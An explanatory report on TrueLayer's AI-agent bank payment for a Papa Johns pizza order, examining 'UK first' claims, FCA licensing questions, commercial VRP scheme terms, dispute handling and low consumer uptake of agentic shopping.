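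It is less clear whether AI agents will provide the missing competition. TrueLayer's chief executive, Simoneschi, predicts that agents will choose the fastest, safest and cheapest payment method instead of the one people use out of habit. But an agent can choose only from the methods its operator has connected, and a customer may tell it to use a particular card. A personal agent also has little reason to minimise the fee, because the shop pays it and the agent works for the buyer.

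The card networks are already making agreements with companies that build agents. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Forms OpenAI and Tencent Partnerships to Drive Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports that Mastercard formed a broad partnership with OpenAI and another with the Chinese technology company Tencent. This gives some support to a warning from Megan Coulson, Hilali's colleague at TrueLayer, that the industry could end up using cards for agents by default, without deliberately choosing them.

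A shift to bank payments would not necessarily take business away from the card companies, either. Visa's account-to-account payment service, Visa A2A, has completed a VRP in the UK. Payments Industry Intelligence's *Visa completes first A2A variable recurring payment in UK* explains that Tink, an open banking company that Visa owns, started the payment and Kroo Bank carried it out. Shops would have more payment methods to choose from, but Visa could sell several of them.

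### Was the pizza order a UK first?

TrueLayer claimed several firsts. The narrowest is that this was the first Pay by Bank payment an AI agent had completed to a named UK retailer. TrueLayer makes a broader claim in its web page description, where it calls the order "The UK's first cardless agentic payment". It also says in the announcement that the trial combined open banking with AI for the first time, which is hard to accept because TrueLayer had shown its own AI shopping prototype in July.

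Press headlines tended to omit the qualifier about a named retailer, which made the claim broader. Tech.eu's *Papa John’s pizza order first UK cardless payment by AI agent* (2026) did this, and TechRadar's *Nine Papa John's pizzas, no credit card* called payment straight from a bank account a UK first.

The qualification about cards is essential, because agents had been buying things by card for at least a year:

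| Date | Agent purchase or announcement | Payment method |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2025 | Mastercard announces the first agent transaction on its network | Card |
| January 2026 | Agent Pay's first purchases in Australia, with a Commonwealth Bank debit card | Card |
| February 2026 | Agent Pay's first authenticated purchases in New Zealand, with Westpac | Card |
| 2 March 2026 | Report of an agent buying a T-shirt in Spain, with Santander and Mastercard | Card |
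| 2 June 2026 | Mastercard reports purchases by banks across Europe on its own site, Priceless.com | Card |
| 2 July 2026 | Visa reports live purchases at independent European merchants | Card |
| 14 July 2026 | HSBC UK reports an agent purchase on a live merchant website | Card |
| 27 November 2026 | TrueLayer announces the Papa Johns payment | Bank account |

Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reported Mastercard's October announcement, and Electronic Payments International gives the dates for Australia and New Zealand. *Santander and Mastercard complete live payment executed by AI agent* (The Independent, 2026) describes the Spanish purchase as a pilot rather than a commercial launch. Santander and Mastercard called it a European first.

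Mastercard's European tests are weak evidence about the UK. *Europe is building the foundations for trusted agentic commerce* (van de Walle, 2026) lists the banks that completed purchases on Priceless.com, and none is British. Mastercard also owns the site, so these purchases did not show that an agent could buy from an independent shop.

Visa's July announcement is much closer to the pizza trial. Visa (2026) named Frasers, a British retail group, and the travel company lastminute.com among the merchants. The participating banks included Barclays, HSBC UK, Nationwide, Revolut, Lloyds and NatWest. Lloyds and NatWest, the two banks that TrueLayer names, had therefore completed agent purchases by card more than four months before the pizza announcement.

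Visa did not match the banks to the shops, so its list does not prove that an agent used a UK card at Frasers. HSBC UK (2026) confirms that an agent completed a purchase on a live website with one of its cards, but does not name the merchant. Agents had probably bought from a UK retailer with a UK card before November, though no published record of such a purchase names both the retailer and the bank.

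Agents could also pay from bank accounts in other countries. India's Unified Payments Interface (UPI) moves money directly between bank accounts. In October 2025 the Indian payments company Razorpay, OpenAI and the National Payments Corporation of India, which runs UPI, announced a pilot for shopping and paying inside ChatGPT, with the online grocer BigBasket among the first merchants. The pilot does not contradict TrueLayer's claim, which covers only the UK, but the general idea of agents paying from bank accounts was at least a year old.

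The broader claim about the first "cardless" payment is harder to defend than the one about Pay by Bank. Software can also pay without a card by using digital currencies, for example, and nobody records every such purchase in the UK.

The bank payment technology was not new either. NatWest, working with TrueLayer, had made the first live variable recurring payment (VRP) by a UK bank years earlier, Finextra reported. In March 2026, GoCardless and Jellyfish Energy completed a recurring Pay by Bank payment without an AI agent, according to FF News' *Recurring Pay by Bank Hits a Major Milestone* (2026).

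As far as public records show, the November 2026 payment was the first to combine an AI agent's request to pay a named UK retailer with money taken directly from a bank account under a standing mandate. TrueLayer's separate claim about the VRP connections of Lloyds and NatWest is easier to check, because the two banks could confirm from their own records whether any earlier agentic payment had used those connections.

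## What must be settled before the public can use it

Before Papa Johns can offer the service to everyone, the firms involved must find out which of them need a licence, and the banks must agree terms for this kind of payment to shops. It is also unclear how many customers would use it.

### Who needs authorisation

On 24 November 2026, three days before TrueLayer announced the pizza order, the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI*. It covers banks, technology companies and social media platforms that want to offer AI agents in financial services. According to Albu, the activities that may need authorisation are payment services, financial promotions, some information services, credit broking and financial advice.

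An agent that only gives information may fall outside the rules. According to Stan (2026), in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*, this changes when an agent starts transactions, moves money, arranges borrowing or makes investment decisions. The firm behind it must then work out which of those activities need the FCA's permission.

A company whose agent sends payment instructions to banks cannot avoid authorisation by calling itself a technology provider or describing the agent as software, because Parliament defines regulated activities by what a firm does. The Payment Services Regulations 2017 exempt firms that give payment companies technical support without holding the money, but that exemption does not cover payment initiation.

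Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) points out that a product can also come to need a licence as it gains features. For example, the maker of an assistant that compares takeaway menus probably needs no payments licence, but might need one if the next version pays the restaurant from the user's bank account.

The FCA has not published a ruling on the pizza trial. Applied to the firms in it, the guidance suggests the following:

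| Firm | Likely position | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Papa Johns | Probably needs no authorisation to sell food and request payment through TrueLayer | An agent that arranges credit, or that sends payments itself |
| TrueLayer | Already authorised for payment initiation | A new service that its permission does not cover |
| Customer's bank | Already authorised | Nothing in this trial, but it must decide whether to accept payments instructed by agents |
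| Maker of a personal agent | Depends on what the agent does | See below |

The maker of a personal agent has the most regulatory questions to settle. If the agent only places an order and Papa Johns collects the money under its own mandate, the maker may not be providing a payment service. If the agent sends instructions to the customer's bank, the maker probably needs authorisation or an authorised partner. Holding the customer's money in a wallet would raise further questions, as would suggesting a loan to pay for a wedding. The FCA can intervene when a firm provides regulated services without permission, and has said it will if necessary.

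### What firms must know about an agent

According to Albu, the FCA expects authorised firms to work out how they will recognise an agent, what consents are in place, what the agent may do and how customers can get help when something goes wrong.

Papa Johns can answer most of these questions about its own agent. The bank knows less, because the payment request may not show that an agent was involved. If the bank wanted to treat agent payments differently, for instance by sending an extra alert, Papa Johns and TrueLayer would first have to label those payments.

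TrueLayer and the bank remain responsible for meeting their obligations even if another company supplies the AI, and their senior managers are accountable. They must understand how much autonomy a system has, what risks it creates and how to control them as they arise. They must also consider whether their own systems and those of their commercial partners can withstand disruption.

The FCA's Consumer Duty requires financial firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers. Duplicate orders are foreseeable, so before connecting the agent to live payments, TrueLayer would have good reason to ask how Papa Johns prevents them. The FCA supervises the payment, but the Duty does not normally apply to restaurants, and most safeguards against a wrong order depend on the restaurant. TrueLayer could close part of this gap by writing minimum checks into its contract with Papa Johns.

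The FCA has not insisted that a person approve every purchase. Business Quarter reports that the FCA's separate guidance for consumers describes both approving individual transactions and setting limits in advance. An ordinary Pay by Bank checkout uses the first approach, and a VRP mandate uses the second. The FCA also encourages consumers to find out what protection they have and to think about what personal information they give an agent.

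### Which rules are in force

Some of the FCA's recent work explains rules that already bind firms, while other parts are examples, tests or plans:

| Item | Position in early December 2026 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Payment Services Regulations, Consumer Duty and rules for senior managers | In force | Binding on the firms they cover |
| *Our approach to Agentic AI* | Published in November | Explains how existing duties apply |
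| Good and poor practice | Published in October, page updated on 1 December | Examples for firms to follow or avoid |
| Joint statement by four regulators | Published in October | Sets out their views on personal agents |
| AI Live Testing | Second group due to finish by the end of 2026 | Supervised trials, with a report to follow |
| Framework for agentic finance | Planned | Not yet binding |
| Agentic Policy Sprint | Planned, with no date when the FCA announced it in November | Discussion among regulators and firms |

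The October statement came from the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which brings together the FCA, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) and the communications regulator Ofcom. A pizza order can concern more than one of them. The CMA enforces consumer law, which matters if a seller's agent misleads customers about a deal. If a chat log records someone's allergies, that is a data protection matter for the ICO. The DRCF had already published a foresight paper on agentic AI in March, to inform debate rather than impose duties.

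The agentic finance framework that PYMNTS reported could do more to settle how personal agents work, because it is due to cover their identity and authority. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, discussed it in her October speech, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (2026).

According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the Mills Review, an FCA review of AI in retail financial services, recognised that the UK does not currently define agent identity and warned that standards developed by the market might not work with one another. For example, a shop that accepts only bank payments might not recognise a personal agent that Visa recognises. The review also says consumers should be able to give an agent authority that is limited, verifiable and easy to withdraw.

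New rules would also have to define authorisation more precisely. Pinsent Masons suggests that regulators might split it into stages, beginning with the customer's permission for the agent to act within specified limits. In the earlier example of the unwanted second pizza, a staged test could separate that permission from the agent's authority to place the second order. A bank would then have a basis for treating the two differently, which present law does not clearly provide.

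The FCA has sent mixed signals about how much new regulation to expect. In April, *Supporting fintech in the next phase of innovation* (Rusu, 2026) promised "no new rules" on AI, and the FCA states on its general AI page that it will rely on existing frameworks. Six months later it was planning a framework for agents. The two positions are compatible if the framework mainly explains how current rules apply. But Mills, who led the review, told the Financial Times that the FCA would need greater authority. According to PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance*, Mills also wanted the government to examine whether financial rules should cover the use of large language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. The government's consultation on the Payment Services Regulations could lead to a change in the law whatever the FCA decides.

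The FCA drew on its supervision, its contact with industry and its test programmes to describe good and poor practice, according to its *AI in financial services* (2026). Its call for clear limits on agents, which O'Hanlon reported, supports the general idea of a mandate, but it is not approval of the pizza trial's limits, which nobody has disclosed.

### AI Live Testing

AI Live Testing comes after the Supercharged Sandbox. Firms use it to test AI applications in live conditions, with help from the FCA and Advai, a London company that specialises in checking AI systems. The second group includes at least one project on agentic payments.

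Rusu named eight participants: Barclays, GoCardless, Experian, UBS, Palindrome, Aereve, Co-Adjute and Lloyds (through Scottish Widows, its pensions and investments business). TrueLayer and Papa Johns are not among them. Neither Rusu nor FF News' *FCA Announces Second Cohort for AI Live Testing* (2026) matches the firms to their projects. GoCardless could plausibly be testing agentic payments because it specialises in collecting money from bank accounts, but so could Barclays.

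Testing began in April 2026 and should finish by the end of the year. An evaluation report should follow in the first quarter of 2027. That report could be more useful than the pizza announcement if the FCA includes failure rates, complaints and the controls that firms used, rather than just a list of successful demonstrations.

### Why shops need terms with the banks

Even with a licence, a provider such as TrueLayer can take VRPs for shops only from banks that give it access to their payment connections. VRPs began as a way to move money between a customer's own accounts, and payments to a business are called commercial VRPs. Without shared terms, each provider has to negotiate access with each bank.

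To reach the customers of ten banks, ten providers would have to negotiate 100 separate contracts. Under a common rulebook, each of the 20 firms could sign up once.

The UK Payments Initiative (UKPI) is an industry body set up to provide such a rulebook. The PSR (2025) reports that 31 firms established it. They included banks, card networks and open banking companies, according to Open Banking Tracker's *Commercial VRP & UKPI*. The PSR had expected the first live payments in the first quarter of 2026, and the scheme launched on 2 June after live trials. Its target at launch was to cover about 75% of UK current accounts.

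The first phase, Wave 1, covers payments to regulated financial services and utilities, and to local and central government. Payment Expert's *Exploring the UK's cVRP moment* (2026) also lists rail companies and charities. UKPI chose sectors with a low risk of fraud and existing consumer protections. Takeaways and other ordinary shops belong to Wave 2.

The Papa Johns trial therefore probably relied on separate arrangements between TrueLayer and the banks, though neither side has published them. UKPI's rules allow its members to join other commercial VRP schemes, and the FCA welcomes competition between schemes in *Open banking takes next step forward with launch of UK Payments Initiative*. Papa Johns could in principle launch with a few willing banks before Wave 2, but customers of other banks would need another way to pay.

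### Who pays whom

The provider pays the customer's bank an access fee for each transaction. For a pizza order under similar terms, Papa Johns would pay TrueLayer for its service, and TrueLayer would pay the access fee to the customer's bank, such as Lloyds or NatWest. The FCA and PSR's *Prioritisation Statement* does not give the amount of the Wave 1 fee.

UKPI sets one fee for all its members through a pricing committee. The committee must be independent of the participating firms, which cannot attend or observe its discussions. It follows pricing principles agreed with the FCA and PSR, and UKPI must tell the regulators about changes.

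These safeguards exist because competing banks would all charge providers the same price, which can create a problem under competition law. Jack Wilson, TrueLayer's public policy lead, told Payment Expert that banks fear the kind of litigation that followed the setting of card interchange fees.

The FCA and PSR have said they will not prioritise an investigation into the pricing arrangements for Wave 1. This assurance is weaker than a finding that the arrangements are lawful, and the regulators can change their minds if new information emerges. It does not cover shops, and it lasts until new legislation takes effect or July 2027, whichever comes first.

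It is harder to judge whether banks want bank payments to succeed, because they earn interchange when customers pay by card. Wilson argues that VRPs also compete with Direct Debits, from which banks earn little or nothing. That is a reasonable answer for an energy bill, but it is less persuasive for a pizza, which a customer would otherwise probably pay for by card.

### When retailers might be able to join

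Wave 2 depends partly on the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which lets the Treasury give the FCA powers over open banking, including a role in pricing or in requiring banks to take part. Wilson expects these powers to reduce the competition law risk because the banks would no longer set the price alone. As of June, the FCA planned to consult on a long-term framework by the end of 2026, subject to that legislation.

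In January, the banking trade body UK Finance published its own plan, *Industry Proposal for a Commercial Model for Wave 2 cVRP* (2026). Duncan (2026) reports in *UK Finance proposes commercial model for ‘Wave 2’ cVRP* that the plan covers fees and options for protecting purchases. Shops cannot rely on its terms because it is a proposal.

There is no firm date for Wave 2:

| Source | Timing for shops |
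|---|---|
| Open Banking Tracker | Second half of 2026 |
| Payment Expert, May 2026 | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
| FCA and PSR | Industry preference for a permanent pricing model by the end of 2026, but no launch date |

One reported date for retailers' terms is June 2027, but the FCA and PSR do not mention it in their statement. The closest date they give is July 2027, by which their assurance on Wave 1 pricing will expire, and that is not a deadline for retail terms. The payments company Yaspa gives no date in *Payments regulation and infrastructure* and warns shops that the fee and protection model remain unsettled. June 2027 is therefore unconfirmed, and shops should avoid promising customers a launch based on it.

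The wait affects some versions of the service more than others:

| Version | Main requirement still to meet |
|---|---|
| Papa Johns' agent, with approval of each payment in the banking app | Connecting the agent to the existing Pay by Bank checkout |
| Papa Johns' agent, with a mandate at a few banks | Contracts that allow retail VRPs at those banks |
| Papa Johns' agent, with a mandate at most banks | Wave 2 terms, or many separate contracts |
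| Personal agent that pays at many shops | Bank terms for retail, a suitable mandate, proof of the agent's identity and possibly authorisation for its maker |

The first version could reach the public soonest. It would be less convenient than the trial, but the customer could check the amount on the bank's own screen.

### How the scheme would handle disputes

The Paypers reports that UKPI's rulebook includes consumer safeguards and processes for resolving disputes. But Yaspa tells shops that their payment provider's terms, not the scheme's rules, determine who bears the cost of a disputed payment. Both could be correct if the scheme governs dealings between banks and payment providers, while a separate contract divides the cost between the provider and the shop.

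Neither arrangement gives the customer a card-style chargeback. This is less of a problem in Wave 1 because its payees already operate under other protections. A customer disputing an energy bill, for example, can use the energy sector's complaints process. Purchase protection matters more in Wave 2, partly because a customer whose pizza never arrives has no equivalent process.

Before joining, Papa Johns should know whether TrueLayer can take back money after a complaint, how long the shop has to respond and what evidence it must supply. When an agent places the order, the evidence should include the chat log and the final basket. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) also advises firms to review how they handle consent, disclosures, complaints and disputes.

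### How many people would use it

The clearest sales figures concern personal agents, and they are tiny. Uber's chief financial officer, Balaji Krishnamurthy, gave the company's figures for Halloween week on an earnings call on 4 November 2026. The roughly 500 food orders and four rides from outside agents made up this share of the total:

504 ÷ 320,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

That is about one order in 635,000. Krishnamurthy said the use of agents was at a very early stage and extremely limited, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *智能体叫车、点外卖“水土不服”，优步、DoorDash高管称没多少人用* (2026).

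Uber's figures do not show how often agents succeed. *AI 打车，拿到“大结果”了吗？* (2026), from another Chinese technology site, 爱范儿, explains that Uber counted only completed journeys and orders that began with another company's assistant. Uber did not say how many people tried and gave up. The count also excludes Uber's own AI features, so it does not measure demand for an agent run by the seller.

Also, not every order in the count shows an agent completing a purchase alone. Uber's connections to ChatGPT and Claude can send the user back to the Uber app for the final booking. A customer who has to switch apps saves little time by starting with an assistant, which may partly explain the low numbers.

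Uber's low figure is unlikely to be peculiar to one app or one week, because other companies report similar results. Tony Xu, chief executive of the US delivery company DoorDash, said in late October that it had received only a few hundred orders from outside agents in total. *AI companies want agents to handle your everyday errands* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports negligible activity at the accommodation company Airbnb.

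The results of the survey that Hilali cites for TrueLayer are more encouraging, especially for meal delivery. But people can be open to an idea without changing how they order dinner. The survey also covers UK shoppers, while Uber's figures cover its whole business, so the gap between them does not show how many people changed their minds.

TrueLayer expects faster change, but its chief executive and Hilali give no checkable sales forecast in their statements. Rusu also expects a major change and compares agentic commerce with the arrival of online shopping 25 years ago. Online shopping now accounts for roughly a quarter of UK retail spending, so even that comparison allows for a slow start.

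Forecasts for VRPs are modest. The economic consultancy Frontier estimated that Wave 1 would account for about 1.2% of the potential market for recurring payments after five years and 3.4% after ten. Those figures are low partly because Wave 1 excludes most shops. Even so, they give reason to doubt that people will use a payment method as soon as it becomes available.

Demand for a merchant's agent could develop differently, because Papa Johns can offer one to customers who already want its pizza. DoorDash is testing a way to order by text message without opening its app, even though it gets few orders from outside agents. Neither example shows that customers will use such a service, but they would not have to adopt a separate assistant first.

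The bank payment could put some of those customers off. Amazon already offers TrueLayer's Pay by Bank in the UK, without an AI agent. Rajni Tiwari, Amazon's UK head of payment acceptance, said in May that only about half of first-time users managed to pay through certain banks. Amazon was holding back marketing of the service until those results improved. A better ordering agent would not fix a failure in the banking app, and a customer whose first attempt fails may not try again.

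Tiwari also said some customers want the extra authentication because it gives them more control over their payments. A shop could let them approve each payment in the banking app and offer a mandate only to those who prefer the convenience.
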